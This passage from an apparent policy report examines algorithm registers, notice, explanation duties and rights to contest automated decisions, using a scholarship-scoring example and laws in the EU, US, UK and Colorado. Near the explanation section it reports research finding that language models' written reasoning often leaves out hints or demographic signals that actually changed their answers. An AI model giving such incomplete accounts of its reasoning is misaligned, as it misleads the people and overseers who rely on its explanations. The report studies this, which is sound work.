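There are clear gaps in what has been published. By the dashboard's list, roughly 140 of 342 municipalities had published nothing, among them Maastricht, Dordrecht and Zwolle, while Amsterdam had 69 entries. It is hard to believe that a city with more than 100,000 people has nothing to list, though this may be true of a small village. A 2025 finance ministry letter, reproduced on berthub.eu, is more informative than any total because it gives the number of systems the tax authority had to deal with. The authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms, dealt with 39 of them and published 35 entries. The agency that pays childcare benefits was not due to finish its own entries until 2026.

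Das and Guha also checked national registers against Public Sector Tech Watch, a European inventory. They matched only 6 of its 135 British records and 9 of its 168 Dutch ones. They warn that an unmatched record doesn't prove a register left a system out, because the sources use different names, dates and definitions. But the same method matched 48 of 65 Norwegian records, so it can find overlap where it exists. The British and Dutch results are weak evidence of gaps in those registers, because the inventory may have taken many of its Norwegian entries from the national list.

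### Whether notice helps the person who gets it

The usual argument for notice assumes that people read it, understand it and can act on it. The first assumption is the most doubtful, at least for privacy policies. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the average reading time was 73 seconds for a text that needed about half an hour. Australia's new disclosures will also appear in privacy policies. A short notice in a scholarship form is more likely to be read, because the applicant has more at stake and less to read, but it will lose that advantage if every form carries one.

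Whether people understand a notice depends on how it is written, and registers are often uninformative or hard to understand. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, cite earlier findings that registers either disclose too little to be useful or are too technical for citizens. Rotterdam's auditors couldn't tell whom their city's register was meant to inform. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, audited two German platforms and concluded that both probably need several changes before they are useful for transparency. Colorado's short notice is easy to understand but contains very little information.

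What people can do with a notice depends mostly on the rights that come with it. A Californian may be able to opt out. New York City's hiring law lets candidates ask for an alternative process but doesn't require the employer to provide one. Someone who needs welfare benefits can't take their claim to another agency. For most people, notice is useful later, if the decision goes against them, because they have to know about a score before they can challenge it or ask for the reasons behind it. This case for notice is more modest than the usual one, but it holds even if most people ignore the text until they are refused.

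### Gaming and trade secrets

Organisations object that people will game a system once they know how it works. The strength of this objection depends on what the system measures. Applicants who learn that grades count may study harder, which does no harm, but those who learn that attendance counts may sign the register and leave, so that the register no longer shows who was present.

California's opt-out gives the college a reason to leave its weights out of the notice, which the regulations don't clearly forbid, or to offer an appeal instead of the opt-out. If the notice included the weights, the applicant could calculate the score of 66.4, see that the program would refuse, and opt out. Everyone else below 70 would do the same, as is their right, and everyone above would stay with the program. The committee would then have to read the applications that the college had bought the program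 to reject.

Both states also protect trade secrets and some information about fraud prevention. In California these exceptions cover only the part of the notice about how the system works, so a business must still disclose the system's purpose and people's rights. In Colorado an organisation that withholds a trade secret must tell the person that it has done so. California's rule on notices does not require this, so an applicant there can't tell whether a notice is short because the system is simple or because the college left something out. Secrecy is still a poor argument against giving notice at all, since a college can disclose that it scores attendance without revealing its formula.

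### Other readers

Notices can also be useful to people whom the decision doesn't affect. A 2025 Dutch government letter, published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, acknowledged that the register was meant mainly for citizens but increasingly served public authorities, supervisors and researchers. In Australia, ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that saves and compares successive versions of agencies' AI statements, so that unannounced changes in wording can be detected. Colorado's public posting serves such outside readers better than a message to each applicant would, because journalists can read it without being applicants themselves.

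Registers may also affect the organisations that fill them in. De Troya and colleagues cite research that describes this as a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", because officials have to find out which systems they run and what the risks are before they can complete an entry. Robodebt's managers might have found it awkward to write down the legal basis for averaging, although the people who misled the Cabinet could presumably have made a false entry in a register too.

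These other readers need more detail than most registers contain. De Troya and colleagues asked eight people from a Dutch municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map a tool that helps caseworkers decide on welfare claims. Together they identified hazards that the register entry alone would not have revealed, including wrongful decisions that claimants could not contest. The group was small and included no claimants, but Das and Guha's comparison of registers also suggests that entries lack necessary detail. Of the registers they compared, only the American one has a field for how to appeal, and agencies often leave it blank.

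## Explaining an individual decision

An applicant who is refused the scholarship will want to know why. The university could describe how its automated system works in general, name the factors that weighed most in this case, or state what would have changed the result. Laws on explanation seldom specify which of these they require, although each can give the applicant a different idea of why the application failed.

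### Three ways to explain a score of 66.4

A general explanation would give the formula and the threshold of 70. For a formula this short, that is nearly a full explanation, because the applicant can enter their own scores (72 for grades, 68 for the test and 50 for attendance) and calculate the result. With a learned model that has thousands of weights, a general explanation doesn't let anyone work out the result from their record.

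The factor that weighed most in a refusal depends on whom the university compares the applicant with, so two correct calculations can give different answers. Grades contributed the most points, 36 of the 66.4, but points gained don't show what held the applicant back. Suppose the average applicant has 68 for grades, 66 for the test and 66 for attendance, which gives a score of 67. Compared with that person, the applicant scored 2 points more for grades and 0.6 more for the test but 3.2 fewer for attendance, so attendance is the reason for the refusal. Now suppose the applicants who only just succeeded averaged 76, 68 and 58, which gives a score of 70. Compared with them, the applicant scored 2 points fewer for grades and 1.6 fewer for attendance, so grades are the main reason.

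A counterfactual explanation avoids the comparison with other people. The university refuses only applicants who score below 70. Grades and the test contributed 56.4 points, so attendance had to contribute at least 13.6. Attendance has a weight of 0.2, so an attendance figure of 68 instead of 50 would have raised the score to exactly 70 and prevented the refusal.

But there is more than one counterfactual. Grades of 79.2 or a test result of 80 would also have been enough. Unless the university mentions all three, it chooses which to mention. An applicant who is told the attendance figure has a reason to check whether a teacher forgot to mark the register, whereas one who is told only the grades figure has a reason to study harder. A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee that a later application will succeed. If the university raises the threshold to 72 next year, an applicant who has improved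 their attendance to 68 will still fail.

### The argument over the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that Article 22 covers. For most of a decade, scholars disagreed about whether this information included the reasons for a particular decision.

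In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the regulation gives people no right to an explanation of an individual decision. It mentions such an explanation only in Recital 71, in the non-binding preamble. Article 22(3), which is binding, lists human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to contest the decision, but no explanation, although the European Parliament had wanted one there. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi also pointed to Articles 13 and 14, which require organisations to send notices containing "meaningful information about the logic involved". Organisations send these notices before they have decided anything, so the notices can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, which presumably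 mean the same thing there.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, so it must be enough to let them use their other rights, such as the right to contest. They also doubted that general and specific explanations are so easy to separate, since anyone who fully understands a system can work out what it does with one set of data. That is true of the scholarship formula but much less true of a large learned model, which hardly anyone fully understands.

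Wachter and colleagues had a strong case on the drafting history. But their reading would, awkwardly, have given people a right to contest a decision without a right to learn the reasons for it.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency, which had told CK little more than her score and that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, went to court and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment.

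An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. The judgment became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in the Vienna administrative court, which appointed an expert. According to the expert, the agency had to give CK her data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It also had to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court asked the EU Court whether the GDPR required so much.

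The EU Court ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the system is. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is an account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court didn't adopt the expert's list. For credit scoring, it suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the agency's real assessment differed from the score it had sent CK, the agency also had to explain the difference.

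One sentence in the English text of the judgment requires only that people can understand which of their data the organisation used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how". This wording fits the rest of the ruling better, because a list of data alone would hardly explain any principles.

Suppose the university sent out its scholarship refusals automatically. It could probably comply with three sentences:

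> Your score was 66.4, and we refuse applicants who score below 70. The program gave you 36 points for your grades (72), 20.4 for your test (68) and 10 for your attendance (50). With the same grades and test result, an attendance figure of 68 would have raised your score to 70.

The Court agreed with Selbst and Powles that the right exists, and its reasoning resembles theirs. It held that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The suggestion about different data, however, resembles a later proposal from the other side of the dispute. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell recommended counterfactuals as a way to inform people without disclosing the model, although they didn't think the GDPR required this.

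### When the explanation contains a trade secret

An organisation can't refuse an explanation merely by calling it a trade secret. Under the ruling, it must give the secret part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't decide this in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret.

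This compromise is fair in principle, but it burdens the person who got too little explanation, because nobody weighs the interests until that person complains or sues. CK's dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and the ruling came more than five years after the first Austrian judgment in CK's favour.

Counterfactuals can also reveal a scoring formula without stating it. The applicant fell 3.6 points short and needed 18 more points of attendance, so each attendance point must add 0.2 to the score. With the counterfactuals for grades and the test, the applicant can recover the whole formula. A few counterfactuals would reveal very little about a large learned model. Companies with simple formulas therefore have the most to lose from giving good explanations, even though applicants could check their formulas most easily.

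### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right generally applies only to solely automated decisions, so it is of little use to an applicant whose file an officer really read. Article 86 of the AI Act was meant for such cases. It applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, apart from systems for critical infrastructure (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, calls the Article 86 right the only one the Act gives to affected persons.

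The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". The Act doesn't cover the scholarship formula, but it would cover a learned model that ranks applicants for admission. If an officer read every file alongside the ranking, the university would have to explain what the ranking contributed and what else counted. This could include the officer's reasons, which an explanation of the model alone would leave out. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR would still mostly govern a fully automatic refusal.

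### Whether Article 86 applies yet

It is less clear than it should be when this right begins, but on the wording of Article 113 it has applied since August 2026. The AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed much of the law on high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended text, in which Article 113 still makes the Act apply from 2 August 2026, with a list of exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and none of the exceptions covers it.

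But Article 86 currently seems to apply to no systems. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes, so no Annex III system has that status yet. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. It covers high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the postponed rules begin. The Act applies to operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Every system a university could be using in December 2026 falls into this category. The most plausible reading is that Article 86 formally applies but gives nobody an enforceable right before 2 December 2027.

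Few lawyers have addressed this question, which is the main reason they don't openly disagree about it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the right's practical reach follows the timetable for high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's alert, notes generally that the Omnibus didn't move dates it doesn't specifically address. That point supports the formal reading of Article 113 but is also compatible with the view that the right has no practical effect yet. No court has ruled on the question.

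Under the same provision, some people will still lack the right to an explanation after 2027. If a private college keeps using a ranking model from 2026 and nobody significantly changes its design, the college may never owe an explanation under Article 86. The Omnibus's preamble extends the exemption to new copies of an old model. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, a deadline that would presumably apply to many public universities.

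Deployers who didn't build their model will also need the developer's help to explain it. Article 13 of the Act requires developers to supply information about how to interpret a high-risk system's output, but this duty also doesn't apply until December 2027. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documents that developers could supply under Article 13 and that could also serve as an explanation to the person affected.

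### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

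The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The regulation expressly rules out "the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score" as an answer. In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took the position that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complex for anyone to identify the reasons.

This is a factor explanation, and it has the weakness shown in the scholarship example. The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. They may, for example, compare the applicant with those who only just passed or with all applicants. With the scholarship's numbers, a lender could list grades first under one method and leave them out under the other. The commentary adds that a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.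 An applicant who reads "length of employment" doesn't learn whether they needed another month in the job or another five years.

### Colorado's description within 30 days

From January 2027, Colorado's new Act will require an explanation in many fields besides credit. The plain-language description that a university there will owe within 30 days of a refusal might read:

> We did not award you a scholarship. A computer program scored your application, and we refused it because the score was too low. To find out what kinds of data the program used, write to the financial aid office.

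The Act's wording doesn't clearly require the description to include the main factors or a counterfactual. An American lender couldn't send a letter like this, because the only reason it gives is a low score. Colorado's rule has the advantage of covering applicants whose files an officer read, as long as the score materially influenced the refusal. Article 86 does not yet have any effect for a similar applicant in the EU.

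### British guidance

The UK had left the EU before the 2025 ruling, so British courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it. The most detailed British account of what makes a good explanation is *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), non-binding guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) wrote with the Alan Turing Institute.

The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation. A "rationale" explanation gives the reasons for the decision and could take any of the three forms above. A "responsibility" explanation names who built and ran the system and whom to ask for a human review. A "data" explanation describes what information the organisation used and where it came from. The other three cover the steps the organisation took to make decisions fair, to make the system accurate and secure, and to consider the system's effects on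 people.

The guidance asks organisations to choose which of the six types of explanation to give according to the setting. Two citizens' juries that the regulator consulted beforehand suggest why the setting matters. Jurors put accuracy ahead of explanation for medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. For a refused scholarship, the "responsibility" and "data" explanations would be particularly useful, because an applicant with an inaccurate attendance record needs to know who keeps the register.

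### Whether the explanation matches the model

All of these duties depend on the organisation knowing why its system produced the result. With a learned model, it often has to estimate the reasons. A common method, SHAP, calculates how much each factor raised or lowered the result relative to an average. For the scholarship formula, it would give the same figures as the comparison with the average applicant: plus 2 for grades, plus 0.6 for the test and minus 3.2 for attendance.

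SHAP is reliable for a formula like this one, but less so for complex models. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how changing a factor would affect the result. A lender could calculate its list of main factors correctly and still mislead an applicant who treats the list as advice on what to change. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, also finds methods for generating explanations inadequate and argues for a broader reading of "explanation".

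Counterfactuals have the advantage that the organisation can test them. It can change the attendance figure to 68, run the same model again and see whether the result changes. This works for a learned model as well as for a formula. Being able to run this test is a good reason to prefer the kind of explanation the EU Court suggested.

The test matters most for language models, which can produce a counterfactual on request that nobody has checked. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and colleagues asked several models to make a prediction and then change the input to alter that prediction. The changes usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually made one too small to alter the prediction. An applicant who followed such advice would either do far more than needed or fail again.

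Language models can also give incomplete reasons for their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated.

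*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) found a similar problem in hiring. The researchers gave models applications that were identical except for signals of race or gender. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias. An employer that copied such reasoning into a rejection letter would therefore leave out a factor that affected the decision, even though the stated reasons sounded sensible.

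### Whether people understand it

There is little evidence on whether explanations work for the people who read them. Ashley Suh and colleagues, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), searched 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI and found only 128 that included a study with human participants. Their keyword search may have missed some, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

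Existing studies often test people who use a system to decide about others. Gaole He and colleagues, in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), asked 306 people to judge loan applications with advice from an AI system. Those who could question a chatbot about the advice understood the system better and trusted it more than those who saw explanations on a dashboard. Both groups followed the advice too often when it was wrong. The researchers suspected that the explanations made people think they understood more than they did.

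The wording of an explanation can also affect how far people follow a system's advice. A 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* gave 63 clinicians advice from an AI system on ordering blood before an operation. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), they averaged 0.50 when they saw only the result, 0.61 with a SHAP chart and 0.73 when the chart came with an explanation in clinical terms. These scores measure how persuasive an explanation is, not how well people understand it, and neither persuasion nor understanding shows that they could spot a wrong decision.

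Unlike these participants, refused applicants see only one case, have no training in the system, and have a strong interest in the result. A university could test its letters quite cheaply by asking a sample of refused applicants which figure counted against them and what it needed to be. If many of them couldn't answer "attendance" and "68", the letter would need rewriting, even if every number in it was correct.

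## The right to contest a decision

A right to contest lets applicants who learn that they were refused the scholarship because of an attendance figure of 50 demand that the university look at the decision again. Laws differ, and scholars disagree, about whether applicants may object to the figure, the way the program used it, or the university's use of a program at all.

### A narrow and a broad meaning

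*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability narrowly. A decision is contestable in this sense if the affected person gets information they can use as a basis for demanding that the organisation revoke it, which includes reviewing or correcting the decision or running the procedure again. To trigger a review, the person needs only evidence of a serious possibility of error, not proof that the decision was wrong. The review then establishes whether the decision should stand. For example, a school report that gives an applicant's attendance as 90 would be enough if the decision used a different figure, even though the report might turn out to be the mistaken record.

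Kars Alfrink and colleagues use "contestability" much more broadly in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023). They mean a continuing procedural relationship between the people subject to decisions and the people who control the system, in which a human can intervene. It is meant to protect people from illegitimate and unjust decisions as well as mistakes. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* takes a similarly broad view. It recommends that government agencies build in contestability from the moment they decide whether to automate, and consult the people a system will affect.

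The choice of definition affects who has to find the problem. Under the narrow definition, applicants look for errors in their own cases. The developer and the organisation must answer the separate question of whether the program is reliable and fair to applicants in general, which Huang and Grote call justification. If the right to contest covers that question too, a university may leave it until an applicant raises it, and few applicants could analyse a whole scoring system. A narrow right is also easier to enforce, because a court can check whether a university reviewed one application more easily than whether it maintained a good relationship with its applicants.

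People who appeal don't limit themselves to the narrow sense of contesting a decision. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues studied appeals against social media moderation in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020). Participants objected to the particular decision, the goal of moderating content, and automation itself. Robodebt continued after people won at the tribunal, which shows the danger of offering only narrow challenges. The narrow definition still seems the better basis for an individual right, provided that other rules make someone accountable for the system as a whole.

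### Correcting, opting out, complaining and suing

A challenge is meant to change the decision, not just correct the record behind it. Under Article 16 of the GDPR, the applicant can require the university to correct the attendance figure from 50 to 90. That article doesn't oblige the university to recalculate the score, so the applicant could still be denied the scholarship after the record is corrected.

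People opt out before the decision, when they don't know what the outcome will be. An applicant who doesn't know that the register is wrong has no particular reason to opt out, but has good reason to contest the refusal later.

A complaint to a regulator brings in an outsider to examine whether the university followed the law. A European data protection authority can order the university to comply and can fine it, but it won't normally decide who deserves a scholarship. A court can give a binding judgment and perhaps award damages, but going to court costs much more and usually takes a long time. A challenge is quicker and cheaper but less independent, because it goes first to the organisation that made the decision.

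Huang and Grote also separate contesting from recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better result next time. Suppose an applicant reads in the refusal letter that an attendance figure of 68 would have been enough. An applicant who skipped classes can use this to do better next year, but one who attended nearly all of them has reason to think that the university has the wrong figure. Recourse assumes that the decision was right, whereas someone who contests it assumes that it was wrong, and the organisation may prefer that they don't find evidence of the error.

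### Four objections to a score of 66.4

The easiest objection to settle is that the data are wrong. If the teacher forgot to mark the register and the true attendance figure is 90, the score becomes 36 + 20.4 + 18 = 74.4, and the applicant passes. Huang and Grote point out that an organisation could find most such errors without an appeal by asking people to confirm their records before it decides.

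A program can also process correct data wrongly. Suppose the applicant joined the school late and attended 50 of the 60 classes held after that. The record correctly contains the number 50, but the program reads it as 50 per cent instead of about 83. The correct score is roughly 73.1. Correcting the record wouldn't help, because every entry in it is true. Robodebt's debts came from this kind of error.

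In other cases the program works as intended, but the rule doesn't fit the person. An applicant whose attendance really was 50 per cent, because they spent months in hospital, will score 66.4 every time the university runs the program. Only someone who can look beyond the score and make an exception can help. Lawfare recommends, at least for public bodies, that a person should be able to present any legally relevant factor, even if the automated system left it out.

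Finally, the applicant may object that the rule is unjust. They might argue that attendance shouldn't count, because counting it penalises students who have to work or look after relatives. If the university removed attendance and scaled up the other two weights to compensate, the score would be 56.4 ÷ 0.8 = 70.5, just enough for the scholarship. But the university can't fairly drop attendance for one applicant and keep it for the rest. A reviewer who hears individual cases usually lacks the authority to change the formula for everyone, so this objection needs the broad kind of contestability, or a court.

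In *Making review rights usable*, published on the research website Contestability, master's student Kerry Thornhill imagines a similar case in hiring. An employer requires twelve months of experience and rejects an applicant whose record shows four. The applicant can question the record, the way the employer applied the requirement, or what the employer inferred from it. They can do none of this if the employer discloses only that it considered "employment information". Drawing on 168 legal cases, Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that even a specific reason may not be enough without access to the evidence behind it.

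### The GDPR's open-ended right

Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires organisations that take solely automated decisions under the contract or consent exception to let people at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If national law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

The article contains no list of grounds, so the applicant could in principle raise all four objections. But it leaves open who should hear the challenge, what standard they should apply, and whether the refusal stands in the meantime. The regulation's general rules give the organisation one month to respond to a request, or up to three for a complicated one. A university might reply within the month that a member of staff had looked at the case and agreed with the program's decision, and claim that it had complied, whether or not the review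 was genuine.

Limiting the right to contest to solely automated decisions is hard to justify from the applicant's point of view, because an officer can rely on a wrong attendance figure as easily as a program can.

### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

From January 2027, an Act passed by the Colorado General Assembly will give people in Colorado two rights after a refusal that software materially influenced. The organisation must tell them, on request, how to obtain and correct the personal data it used. It must also give them an opportunity for human review and reconsideration, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction doesn't have that limit, but the organisation doesn't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant could therefore correct the 50 but not the 66.4. If a language model had given their personal statement 40 out of 100,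 they could only ask for a review.

The Colorado Department of Law supplied much of the detail in its August 2026 draft rules, which it has since revised. Under the August draft, the refusal letter would have to state the principal reasons and any score the outcome depended on. If the university got the attendance figure from a school and has no documents to support it, the applicant's word would be enough to establish that the figure is wrong. If the applicant asked, the university would then have to repeat the decision with the corrected figure and send them the result. Where possible, it would have to suspend the refusal in the meantime.

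The reviewer would also have to choose a kind of review that could change the outcome. If the program seems to have malfunctioned, the reviewer may have it fixed and run again. If the program lacked important information or the case is unusual, the reviewer would normally look at the person's own evidence. The university would have 10 days to acknowledge a request for review, and 45 days from receiving it to complete the review and answer.

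An organisation that doesn't want to review a decision could argue that a review isn't "commercially reasonable". The August draft lists seven factors for judging this, including the harm to the person, whether the organisation can reverse it, the cost of the review, and the organisation's size. The organisation must prove its case with specific evidence. If a refusal severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, such as housing, the department would presume that a review is reasonable. That presumption probably doesn't cover a scholarship, but a university would still struggle to prove that it couldn't afford to check one attendance register.

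In one of the draft's examples of how little a review may involve, a store's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at any other evidence. Such a review doesn't help a customer who thinks the threshold itself is unfair.

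Colleges subject to the student records law FERPA may use their existing procedures for correcting records and hearing appeals if these include a reasonable way to ask for correction and reconsideration. As with notices, it is unclear how well these procedures would serve applicants who never enrolled.

Business groups take the duty to provide human review seriously. Crenshaw suggested that if the Chamber of Commerce didn't get the delay it wanted, the duties should be phased in, starting with human review.

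### California's choice belongs to the business

A Californian business can offer a human appeal instead of the opt-out, so it decides which one people get. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Colorado, where people can ask for a review after a refusal but can't opt out.

Either the right to opt out of an automated decision or the right to appeal it can be better, depending on the problem. An applicant who knows that a long illness will lower their attendance figure is better off opting out, because a committee can then consider the illness from the start. An applicant whose attendance was recorded wrongly needs an appeal. A business will probably offer whichever right is cheaper. A college that refuses few applicants can expect few appeals, but one that refuses most of them may prefer to let a few cautious applicants opt out.

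### Kaminski and Urban's four models

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban classify rights to contest a decision by two questions. The first is whether legislators set details such as deadlines and the form of a complaint in advance, or grant a right and leave others to work out the procedure. Kaminski and Urban call the detailed kind a contestation rule and the open kind a contestation standard. The second question is whether the law provides only a procedure or also the grounds on which a person can win. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises this classification.

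The two questions give four models, and Kaminski and Urban studied four existing schemes that illustrate them:

| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | US copyright takedowns | US credit card billing errors |
| Standard | GDPR, Article 22(3) | EU "right to be forgotten" |

Under American copyright law, someone whose video a platform has removed can send a counter-notice. The platform must then generally restore the video within 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues, and it doesn't have to decide who is right. The law on credit card bills also sets deadlines, and it defines what counts as a billing error, so cardholders know which complaints should succeed. The EU's right to be forgotten lets people ask a search engine to remove results about them that are, for example, inadequate or no longer relevant. The right gives people grounds for a request, but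 search engines had to design most of the procedure themselves.

A scholarship rule that lists grounds for objection might give applicants 30 days to object that the register is wrong or that illness caused their absences, and require the university to recalculate the score if they are right. This would settle common cases predictably, but it would shut out applicants whose absences had an unlisted cause, whom an open standard could accommodate. Colorado is moving from an open standard for review, set out in its Act, towards a rule of this kind. The department's draft adds deadlines and procedure, but few grounds apart from inaccurate data.

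### How many people appeal and how many win

The largest figures on contested decisions come from online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why they have removed a post or suspended an account, and to let the user complain free of charge. Platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. According to the European Commission, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in roughly the first two years of the Act, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30 per cent. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, whose decisions don't bind the platforms. In the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and they overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

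Platforms made many billions of moderation decisions over the same two years, so users contested only a small share. A low rate is less worrying here than for loans, because much of the removed material is spam whose senders don't bother to complain. The Commission's totals also include decisions by human moderators.

YouTube's figures are older but cover a system that is almost entirely automatic. Content ID compares uploaded videos with a library of copyrighted works and makes claims on the owners' behalf. In the first half of 2021, it made over 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, about one in 200, and 60 per cent of the disputes ended in the uploaders' favour, including those where the copyright owner didn't respond.

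A health insurer's refusal is closer to a consequential decision, although the figures also mix human and automated refusals. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that people with plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed the refusal in 44 per cent of these appeals. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to public insurance for older Americans, patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of refused requests for advance approval that year and won at least partly in 81.7 per cent of those appeals.

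These success rates are not error rates for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The decisions they don't appeal are probably better on average. On YouTube, successful disputes amount to about 0.3 per cent of all claims. This is a rough minimum for the share of claims that were wrong or not worth defending, and the true share could be much higher.

There seem to be no comparable figures for challenges under Article 22(3), because the GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish them. Colorado won't provide such figures either. Its attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and the time organisations are given to fix violations, but not on how many people asked for a review or the outcomes of those reviews.

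### The case for the right

The strongest reason for a right to contest is that it makes decisions more accurate. Applicants know things the university doesn't, such as which classes they attended, and they have a strong incentive to point out mistakes. Platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions on appeal, and even if some of those reversals were merely generous, a great many almost certainly corrected errors.

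Another reason to let people contest decisions is dignity. A person who can respond to a decision about their life takes part in it, and this has some value even if they lose. No experiment could refute this argument, but an organisation can't use it to work out how much to spend on hearing people whose scores are correct.

Supporters also argue that people accept decisions more readily if they can challenge them. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), a study of Chicago residents, found that residents' views of legal authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair, not only on whether they had won. This may not carry over to automated systems. Vaccaro and colleagues tested several ways to appeal moderation decisions, and none made participants see the decisions as fairer or more trustworthy than when there was no appeal. An appeal form evidently doesn't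 create legitimacy by itself, and perhaps it shouldn't if the organisation ignores the appeals.

### Objections and replies

As critics point out, the figures show that hardly anyone uses the right. That doesn't make it worthless to those who do, but it does mean an organisation can't treat a lack of appeals as proof that its system works. If one in 200 refused applicants appeals, a fault that affects 100 of them will probably produce no appeal. Asking every applicant to confirm their record would catch far more wrong entries than an appeal form, though it wouldn't reveal a fault in the processing.

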